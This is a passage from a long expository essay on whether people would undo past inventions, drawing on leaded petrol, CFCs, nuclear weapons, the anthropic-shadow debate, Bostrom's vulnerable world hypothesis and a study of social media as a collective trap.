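By then American drivers were already switching to unleaded petrol, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had begun fitting in 1975 to clean up exhaust. Poorer countries switched much later. Smithsonian Magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021) reports that 117 countries were still using leaded petrol less than twenty years before July 2021, when Algeria, the last of them, used up its supply. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

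### Counting lost IQ points

To estimate how much harm lead did to a whole population, researchers first need to know how much was in children's blood. Surveys from 1976 to 1980 found that nearly 80% of American children aged six months to five years had blood lead levels above 10 µg/dl, and 99.8% had levels above 5 µg/dl, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The estimated level in people before the industrial age was 0.016 µg/dl.

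*Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 µg/dl, and only another 2.5 points from 10 to 30. On those figures, a child at 30 µg/dl lost 9.9 points, three-quarters of them from the first 10 µg/dl. Officials who worried only about levels above 60 µg/dl were therefore missing most of the harm.

McFarland and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to everyone living in the United States in 2015. They used blood surveys where these existed. For older people, they estimated childhood exposure from how much leaded petrol was sold when those people were children. They estimated a total loss of about 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 points per person. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* quotes the total as the loss caused by leaded petrol.

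Nobody would notice losing 2.6 IQ points. Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, explains that studies often call such effects "clinically insignificant" because they consider one child at a time, though a small effect on many children can be a large burden. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. If everyone's score fell by 2.6 points, that share would rise by about half, to 3.4%.

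The nine-digit total is less certain than it looks. Children who breathed more exhaust were often poorer, and researchers may not have fully separated the effects of lead from those of poverty. An ordinary blood test also can't show whether lead came from petrol, paint or pipes. But the timing of changes in blood lead suggests that petrol was a major source. Shanghai began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997. The share of its children with more than 10 µg/dl of lead in their blood then fell from 57.8% to 25.7% in one year, and to 5.8% by 2006, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Other sources of lead may have shrunk too, but it is hard to think of one that could explain such a fast drop.

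### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Midgley's team replaced them with a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that was neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it. This time his demonstration was fair, because CFCs are safe to breathe in small amounts. He died in 1944, before anyone knew enough about the upper atmosphere to warn him of other dangers.

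In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where all the CFCs were going. Almost nothing near the ground reacts with these gases, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that shields people from most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

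ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, although manufacturers called the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer unproven. In 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs, on 16 September 1987. The treaty first required only a 50% cut, but later amendments banned CFCs. Every country has ratified it, and its parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

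The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole appeared. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

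A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to unusually strong winds that trapped cold air over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol allows factories to use some ozone-depleting substances to make other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) finds that about 3.6% of the amount produced escapes, compared with the 0.5% assumed in the reference case, and estimates that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions and tropics by about seven years.

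### The world avoided

Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. They let emissions of CFCs and similar gases grow by 3% a year and followed the chemistry, winds and temperatures to 2065. In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole lasts all year. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses, and by 2060 sunburning radiation on a summer day in northern mid-latitudes has more than doubled.

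Health researchers can combine ultraviolet levels from such simulations with data on how skin cancer rises with exposure. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (IGSD, 2026) puts the number of skin cancer cases avoided in the hundreds of millions. IGSD is an environmental policy group that campaigns for such treaties, but the US government's estimates for Americans alone are also in the hundreds of millions. These estimates generally assume that people would have spent as much time in the sun as before, but they would surely have spent less if they were burning twice as fast.

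The simulation makes a similar assumption about governments, since it lets CFC use grow for decades while the ozone layer disappears. As with Fogel's canals, the answer depends heavily on what people would have done instead. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues published a more cautious estimate that covered only the years up to 2013. They found that the Antarctic hole would by then have been 40% larger without the treaty. The treaty's true benefit is probably well below the 2065 figures, because some later treaty would have taken its place. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even a ten-year delay would have been seriously harmful.

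Both simulations estimate the value of withdrawing CFCs, but they don't assess whether inventing them was worthwhile. CFCs gave people safer refrigerators for half a century, so a person could reasonably be glad both that Midgley developed them and that governments banned them. Far fewer people are glad that leaded petrol was developed.

### How withdrawn inventions drop off the list

People who say that nobody would undo past inventions are usually thinking of the car and the refrigerator. Leaded petrol and CFCs were part of those inventions, but engineers replaced both, and people now remember the products as successes. People have forgotten other withdrawn inventions. American shoe shops once had thousands of X-ray machines that let customers see their toes inside new shoes, and in the 1920s people bought drinking water laced with radium as a tonic.

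Survivorship bias gets into the track record when people forget the inventions they withdrew. Suppose there have been 100 disruptive inventions, 70 good and 30 bad, and that people withdrew 25 of the bad ones and forgot about them.

| Invented example | Good | Bad | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Withdrawn and forgotten | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Inventions people remember | 70 | 5 | 93% |

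Someone who consults the remembered list would give a new invention a 7% chance of being bad, when the right figure is 30%.

People forget good inventions too, usually because something better replaced them. If they forgot half of the good ones in this example, the remembered list would have 35 good and 5 bad, or 88% good. The bias would disappear only if people forgot the same proportion of each kind. Bad inventions probably disappear faster, since people have a reason to get rid of them.

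Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because they did so much harm. A defender of the argument from past technologies can object that they have not been forgotten, since schoolchildren learn about them. But a complete list of withdrawn inventions would also include less famous ones, such as the X-ray machines. Nobody has that list, so nobody knows whether the true share of good inventions is closer to 70% or 93%.

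### How often alarms have been false

Leaded petrol also bears on the claim that alarm is a poor guide because people raise it about good and bad inventions alike. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2013, has chapters on lead in petrol and on other hazards, such as mercury and the pesticide DDT. In most of its cases, and in all of those in an earlier volume from 2001, somebody gave a warning and the authorities failed to act.

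These volumes can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors looked for warnings that people should have heeded. In 2001 they noticed this problem and invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched for false alarms more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as over-regulation or health scares, most of them from a few authors critical of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. To judge this, they looked first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, then to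 journal articles. Hansen and Tickner describe this work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume.

Four of the 88 alleged false alarms proved to be false. One was the American response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated millions against an epidemic that never came, and some people died as a result of the campaign. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which critics had called harmless but which had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. The evidence on another third was still unsettled.

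Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". In their sample, clear cases of real risk outnumbered clear false alarms by about seven to one. This gives their conclusion some support, because the sample came largely from people trying to prove that regulators overreact, who presumably picked their best examples.

But the count of four depends heavily on the definition. Hansen and Tickner don't count an alarm as false if nobody acted on it, however wrong it was. Their four therefore exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. This definition makes sense for judging regulators, but both cases are false alarms when the question is whether alarm is evidence of danger. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers used questionable criteria to label highly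 uncertain risks as "real".

Some of the unsettled cases have probably also become clearer. Hansen and Tickner classed brain cancer from mobile phones as unsettled, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. If the unsettled cases all proved harmless and had all led to regulation, the false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33 of the 88.

False alarms are probably common, but far fewer of them lead to regulation. Regulators usually want more than public worry before they act. Henderson could point to a known poison and to dead workers, and Molina and Rowland had a chemical mechanism that others could test. De Strata, the friar who complained about printing, had no evidence of either kind.

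### The reply that societies correct their mistakes

The defender has a good reply. People found out that leaded petrol and CFCs did harm, and stopped using them. It is therefore fair to judge the whole process of trying inventions, keeping the good ones and dropping the bad ones, and that process has left most people far better off. On this view, the 25 forgotten inventions in the example above are a success.

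We can extend the example to test this. Suppose each good invention adds one unit of benefit a year for a century, and each bad one does one unit of harm a year for as long as people use it.

- The 70 good inventions add 7,000 units.
- The 25 withdrawn inventions cost 500 units if people take 20 years to withdraw each of them.
- The 5 bad inventions that nobody withdraws cost 500 units.

The total gain is 6,000 units, compared with 4,000 if people had never withdrawn anything. If people took 80 years instead of 20 to withdraw the bad inventions, the gain would be 4,500, which is still large. So the reply holds even when correction is slow, as long as the bad inventions are about as bad as the good ones are good. But if one of the withdrawn inventions did 300 times as much harm per year as the others, it would do 6,000 units of harm in its 20 years and cancel almost the entire gain.

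Defenders can add that correction seems to be getting faster. Governments agreed on a CFC treaty 13 years after the first warning, whereas the first serious American limits on lead came half a century after Henderson's warning.

The reply changes the argument's conclusion. A good record for the whole process is a reason to let people try new inventions and watch what happens. It gives much less reason to expect any particular invention to be worthwhile, since the process works partly by discarding those that aren't. The record of corrected mistakes also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

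### What correction needs

People have to detect an invention's harm before they can act on it. Leaded petrol lowered some children's IQ by a point or two and others' by several, which no parent could have noticed. Even after five workers had died from lead exposure, scientists needed more than fifty years to produce convincing evidence that it harmed children. Ozone loss was also invisible, and scientists detected it because the British had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

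The harm also has to be reversible, at least for the people who come later. Sunlight makes new ozone all the time, so the layer can recover once the chlorine has gone. Lead permanently damages children's brains, so banning it protected children born afterwards but not people who had already grown up with it, many of whom are still alive. Like the handloom weavers, they were harmed by a mistake whose correction benefited others.

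Correcting the harm from an invention takes time, so the harm has to be slow enough to allow it. The Antarctic ozone hole should close about 79 years after the Montreal Protocol. A large nuclear war might do most of its damage within a week, which would leave no time for correction.

It is much easier for people to give up a technology when they have a substitute. Refiners could make good petrol without lead, and chemical companies expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. But the first replacements, HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, and the next, HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) reports that governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs as well, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

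Finally, somebody has to raise the alarm and other people have to take it seriously. Manufacturers attacked Molina and Rowland's theory for years. Two psychologists who had worked for the lead industry's side accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, and investigators cleared him. If the public had reasoned that people always fear new inventions and are always wrong, it would have had an excuse to ignore all three scientists. The defender's best reply therefore works only if people don't use the argument from past technologies to dismiss alarms.

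Luck also helped. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, noted that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, atom for atom. He said that if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its refrigerants, there would have been an ozone hole over the whole world in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

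## Nuclear weapons: when a catastrophe would leave few people to judge

Many people wish nobody had invented nuclear weapons, so the claim that hardly anyone would undo earlier inventions is false in this case. The United States built the first ones in 1945 and that August dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki, killing roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people. Governments withdrew leaded petrol and CFCs once they accepted that these were harmful, but they have kept nuclear weapons.

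Nuclear weapons also make it harder to learn from the record, because a large enough war would leave far fewer people to look back on it, and perhaps none. The eight decades without a nuclear war are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

### Polls on whether people regret the bomb

In January 1947 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans to name the greatest invention of all time, and 17% named the atomic bomb, second only to electricity (Winseman, 2005, *Electricity Retains Power as Greatest Invention*). Gallup also asked which invention people wished had never been made, and 29% named the bomb, far more than named anything else. By 2005 fewer than one American in 200 called the bomb the greatest invention.

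YouGov (2014) polled 1,000 American adults on the same subject for The Economist. Nuclear weapons again headed the list of inventions people wished did not exist, with 22%. Guns and gunpowder got 10%, as did telephones, especially mobile ones. A third of people could think of nothing they would reject, compared with nearly half in 1947.

Although only 22% named the bomb, this is weak support for the argument from past technologies, because someone whose first thought is mobile phones may regret the bomb too. When pollsters ask about the bomb directly, far more people say they regret it. The next table gives the percentages of Americans who called its development or invention a good or a bad thing. The figures up to 1998 are Gallup's, from Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. The last row comes from YouGov's *A-bomb legacy* (2015), so it isn't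 strictly comparable.

| Year | Good thing | Bad thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 69% | 17% |
| 1947 | 55% | 38% |
| 1949 | 59% | 29% |
| 1990 | 37% | 56% |
| 1998 | 36% | 61% |
| 2015 | 20% | 62% |

By comparison, when YouGov (2023) asked about the internet and the smartphone, 10% and 13% of Americans called them bad for humanity.

In September 1945, the month after Japan surrendered, George Gallup wrote that people thought the bomb had hastened the end of the war and pointed the way to useful atomic energy, according to his polling company. Later generations have judged the bomb with more knowledge and less relief. Their judgement also avoids some of the problems with our approval of farming, because few people have built their lives around nuclear weapons. Status quo bias should make people more willing to accept a weapon that has existed since before most of them were born, but they still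 regret it.

Still, respondents have to guess what the world would have been like without the bomb, just as people do with electricity. These polls also covered only Americans, whose country had the bomb first and is the only one to have used it.

Regretting an invention is different from wanting to give it up. In 1947, 55% of Americans thought developing the bomb had been a good idea, but 70% wanted their country to keep making it, according to Time. YouGov (2025) found that 69% think nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous and 9% think they make it safer. Only 12% think countries should give them up regardless of what others do, while 56% think countries should do so only if every country does. So nuclear weapons have lasted without most people's approval, because no country wants to disarm first. Someone could also wish that nobody had invented the bomb and still be glad that the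 United States got it before Nazi Germany.

### Whether the bomb kept the peace

Many strategists think nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. If each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither can gain by attacking, and both sides' leaders know it. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945, and the second killed perhaps 70 million people. They have not fought an all-out war with one another since. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders both made concessions, apparently in large part because they feared nuclear war.

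If this is right, the polls are weaker evidence against the defender, because people who wish the bomb away may be picturing a peaceful world without it. But they may not be ignoring deterrence. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner report in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy* that Americans think their arsenal has a deterrent effect but are less sure whether it makes them safer. In Pew Research Center's survey of 5,044 adults, *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), 26% said the development of nuclear weapons had made the United States safer, and 47% said less safe.

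It is hard to test whether deterrence kept the peace, because there is only one history. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the winners' satisfaction with its outcome, would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, calculated in 2018 that the long peace is not yet unusual by the standards of the period since 1823. It would have to last another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation.

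Political scientists have also compared pairs of countries, and one analysis implied that two countries with nuclear weapons were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other. In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller redid the comparison with methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, so the data could hardly settle the question. India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept the war small.

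Even if deterrence did prevent a world war, it may have been a bad gamble. Suppose that without the bomb there would certainly have been a third world war, fought with ordinary weapons, which killed 100 million people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight. Other scientists expect less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. If five billion is right, the bomb saved lives on average only if the chance of such a war, over the whole eight decades, was below

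100 million ÷ 5 billion = 2%.

A risk of 1% a decade adds up to 7.7% over eight decades, which is nearly four times too high. The case for the bomb is stronger if it prevented several wars or if most nuclear wars would have been small, and weaker if a third world war was never certain. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't settle whether the risk was justified, since a reckless gamble can turn out well.

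### Two near-accidents

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each was about 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One bomb's parachute opened, and that bomb went through most of the steps it would have in a real attack. Parker Jones, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. An explosion would probably not have started a war, because the American government would soon have realised that the bomb was its own, but it could have killed a great many people.

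The second near-accident could have led to war. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

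Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and ground radar would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. Optimists can fairly say that the safeguards worked in both cases, but pessimists can reply that one safeguard was a single switch and another was Petrov's guess that the alarm was false.

How much this record should worry us depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Suppose there have been ten alarms as serious as Petrov's. The chance that at least one would lead to war was 18% if each had a one in 50 chance of doing so, but only 1% if each had a one in 1,000 chance.

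Every near-accident in the history books ended without a nuclear war. The books could hardly contain one that ended with everybody dead.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) use that name for the disasters we can't find in our past because we wouldn't be here if they had happened. They argue that this gap in the historical record, an observation selection effect, makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes. They mostly discuss natural disasters, but they list global nuclear war among the threats to human existence.

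Their simplest example concerns a huge volcanic eruption. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given million years, and suppose that intelligent life survives only 10% of eruptions. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 have one and survive it. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left, only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, so people who judged the danger by how often survivors had seen an eruption would put it 5.5 times too low. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, this factor is

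(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that nobody should trust the historical record as a guide to how likely an event is if that event would kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* about events that could destroy the Earth or the universe.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks it shortens the time the Earth will stay habitable by a factor of only 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, leaving at least millions of years. A tenfold error would matter much more for nuclear war, where the risk may already be a few per cent a decade.

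Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone is either 1% or 20% a decade, and that at first the two seem equally likely. Then eight decades pass without a war. At 1% a decade, the chance of getting this far is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At 20%, it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(20% risk, given survival) = (0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 15%.

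Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow replies that we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had survived, whatever the true risk was. On this view, our survival is no evidence about the risk, so it doesn't change the probability that the risk is 20%. The disagreement makes a large difference to the forecast.

| How to treat the eight decades | Chance that the risk is 20% a decade | Chance of a war in the next decade |
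|---|---|---|
| Survival is ordinary evidence | 15% | 4% |
| Selection cancels the evidence | 50% | 10.5% |

A 4% chance is not very comforting either. On the same figures, the chance of a war at some point in the next century would be about 22%.

A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, which weakens the anthropic shadow even for people who accept it. Suppose a war would leave only 40% as many people. Of 1,000 worlds with a 20% risk of war per decade, 168 get through eight decades without one. The other 832 end up with as many people as 333 undamaged worlds. About a third of all the people in the 1,000 worlds would therefore look back on eight decades without a nuclear war, compared with about 97% if the risk were 1%. We do look back on such decades, which is a reason to think that the risk is low. If the two risks were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the risk is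 20% falls to about 26%. It would fall to about 15% with no shadow and stay at 50% with a full one.

### The case against the shadow

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that survival is ordinary evidence about the risk of a disaster, even one that would have killed everyone. He accepts that survivors tend to have had fewer disasters than one would expect from the true risk. But long survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel exactly. People can therefore use the historical frequency as a rough estimate of the risk, provided the record is long enough.

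For example, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 10% or 50%, life survives one eruption in ten, and the inhabitants of a planet find that two eruptions happened in the last 20 periods. The probability of exactly two eruptions is about 29% if the risk is 10%, and about 0.02% if it is 50%. To find the probability of two eruptions *and* survival, we multiply both figures by 0.1 × 0.1, the chance of surviving both eruptions, so the ratio between them stays the same. Once the inhabitants know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from having survived them.

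The factor of 5.5 correctly compares a known risk with what survivors of that risk will typically have seen. But the inhabitants don't know the risk and are trying to work it out from what they have seen, so applying the factor to their problem is a mistake. Thomas compares this mistake to neglecting the base rate, as when a doctor trusts a negative test and forgets how likely the patient was to be ill before the test.

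In other cases, selection can make survival almost useless as evidence. Thomas describes a researcher, David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians however bad it was. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would have been good evidence. The dispute about the anthropic shadow is partly about which of these cases our own survival resembles.

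To settle whether our survival is evidence about the risk, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth and learns that it has had some eruptions, none of which caused extinction. Its survival is clearly evidence for her, because she could have found it dead. Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how this could bear on volcanoes, so they should reach the same conclusion. By the same reasoning, a Martian who had watched eight decades pass without a nuclear war should now give the 20% risk a probability of only 15%, and so should we.

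Believers in the shadow tend to reply that Jack, unlike Jill, couldn't have seen anything else. As a commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* puts it, "you know by definition you're one of the observers that wasn't wiped out". *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers this with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If survival had taught you nothing, you would have no reason to keep the same gun. But a player who keeps it has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, and a player who switches has about one chance in 1,000. This seems to refute the idea that people can never learn from their own survival. The belief also has practical consequences, since a planet's inhabitants would face the same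 choice when deciding where to live.

Thomas assumes that people should match their confidence to the known chances in the ordinary way, even when an event affects how many people will ever exist, and he admits that this is contested. Some philosophers instead reason from the position of someone who doesn't yet know which person in history they are. On some versions of that approach, finding that we live early in human history is evidence that there won't be many people after us. This is known as the doomsday argument, and it is a reason to expect catastrophe whatever the historical record looks like. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concludes that the shadow works only as a special case of this argument. It requires that there be many inhabited planets and that we count ourselves as a random pick from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. Nobody has given a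 good reason for choosing exactly that group.

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* makes the same case from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. It argues against the view that "we survived the cold war without nuclear war" is not evidence of anything. Some people still reason from the anthropic shadow. In the comments on akarlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025), a reader likened it to believing that a psychic power from God protects civilisation from extinction. The comparison is fair to anyone who expects observer selection to protect us in future. But selection can only affect what we find when we look back, so if the shadow were real, we would be in more danger than we think.

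Thomas seems right, which helps those who argue from past technologies, because nobody can dismiss the whole record of inventions by pointing out that we had to survive to compile it. Eight decades is still a short record, though, and it should include near-accidents. Petrov's false alarm resembles an eruption that left survivors, and it was more likely to happen if the risk of war was high than if it was low. The 15% figure leaves it out, so the proper figure is somewhat higher.

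### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody has a good way of telling in advance which balls are black, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

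Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example of a technology that could have been a black ball. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and usually only a government can afford the large factories that produce them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard the bomb would be to make, so it was lucky that it turned out to be hard.

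On Thomas's argument, a long run of draws without a black ball is evidence that there are none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how rare black balls might be. If one ball in 20 were black, the chance of drawing 100 in a row without a black one would be about 0.6%, so such a record practically rules that out. If one in 1,000 were black, the chance would be 90%, so the record is only weak evidence against it. Yet at that rate, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next 1,000 would be 63%. Later balls may also be more dangerous, because inventions have become more powerful.

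Another objection to Bostrom's urn is that an invention's colour isn't fixed, because the harm it does depends on laws, on who has it and on what other inventions exist to defend against it. Dangerous germs were a greater threat before vaccines. People also choose what to work on, whereas someone drawing from an urn can't choose. Bostrom accepts much of this. He recommends speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones, which would be pointless if the draws were random. But the more harm one person can do, and the faster they can do it, the less time there is for a defence.

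Critics also worry about the remedy. If a new technology (a "black ball", in Bostrom's terms) could put mass destruction within anyone's reach, the only reliable protection might be a worldwide authority able to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom describes what such surveillance might look like and recognises that it could be abused. A government that could stop every private bomb-maker could also stop every opponent, perhaps permanently, which would itself be a catastrophe. Refusing to develop new technologies is risky too, because one of them may be the cure for the next plague.

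Finally, people can sometimes assess a technology's dangers before they try it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about six megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

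## Social media: users who would prefer that it did not exist

Countries keep nuclear weapons that many of their citizens regret, because none wants to disarm first. Some people may likewise stay on social media because they don't want to leave before others do. Billions of people use apps such as TikTok and Instagram, and nobody forces them to. Economists normally take such a choice as evidence that a product benefits the people who choose it. People who point out that hardly anyone would give up past inventions are making much the same inference.

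In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked what it would be worth to each student if everyone at her university left too. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing by experiment whether users would undo a technology.

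### Two ways to value an app

An app can be worth having once everyone else has it and still leave its users worse off than if it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures of what a user gains. Individual consumer surplus is her gain from having the app when others already have it, and product market surplus is her gain compared with a world without the app.

surplus given others' use = (well-being on the app while others use it) − (well-being off the app while others use it)

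surplus against non-existence = (well-being on the app while others use it) − (well-being if nobody used it)

A user's surplus from an app given that others use it equals her surplus compared with the app not existing if a person without the app is no worse off when other people have it. The same condition presumably holds for kettles. The two surpluses differ if a person without the app feels left out. A user is in a trap when the first surplus is positive, so she stays, but the second is negative, so she would rather the app didn't exist.

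Most research has measured only how much people value a platform when others are also using it. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed 19,923 American users and found that they valued a month of access at $78 for X, $87 for LinkedIn, $91 for Instagram and $101 for Facebook. Although these are large sums for free products, the participants were considering leaving while everyone else stayed, so the figures can't show how many of them would prefer that nobody had the app.

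### Three offers

In the summer of 2023 Bursztyn and colleagues asked each student whether she would accept a given sum to deactivate her account for four weeks, and raised or lowered the sum until they knew the least she would accept to within $20. A computer then drew an offer at random. If a lottery picked her and the offer was above her minimum, she would receive the full offer for deactivating. Her minimum affected whether she would deactivate but not how much she would receive, so she had no reason to exaggerate it.

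They then asked for her price again, supposing that they had also asked every other participating student at her university to leave for money. Finally, they let her choose whether all the participating students, herself included, would leave for four weeks or all would stay. If she wanted everyone to leave, they asked whether she would still want it if she could have $20, or $100, for letting everyone stay. A student "willing to pay" is therefore one who would turn down money to have everyone leave.

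The researchers asked another group of students the same questions about map apps, such as Google Maps, which should not make anyone feel left out. The table shows the answers of people who used each app, taken from the paper and its published appendix.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 371 | 235 | 272 |
| Average price for leaving on one's own | $55 | $47 | $49 |
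| Average price for leaving when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average value of the app existing for everyone (negative if users would pay to be rid of it) | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% | 26% |

Nearly all TikTok users (92%) wanted money to leave on their own, yet most would have paid for everyone to leave. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid for this, and the average amount was $65. Some accounts give slightly different figures for users, such as the $59 and $28 for TikTok in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026), which come from a 2023 draft.

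On average, students valued being on TikTok with everyone else at $24 less than nobody being on it. They expected leaving on their own to be $55 worse than staying, which implies it was $79 worse than nobody being on TikTok. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

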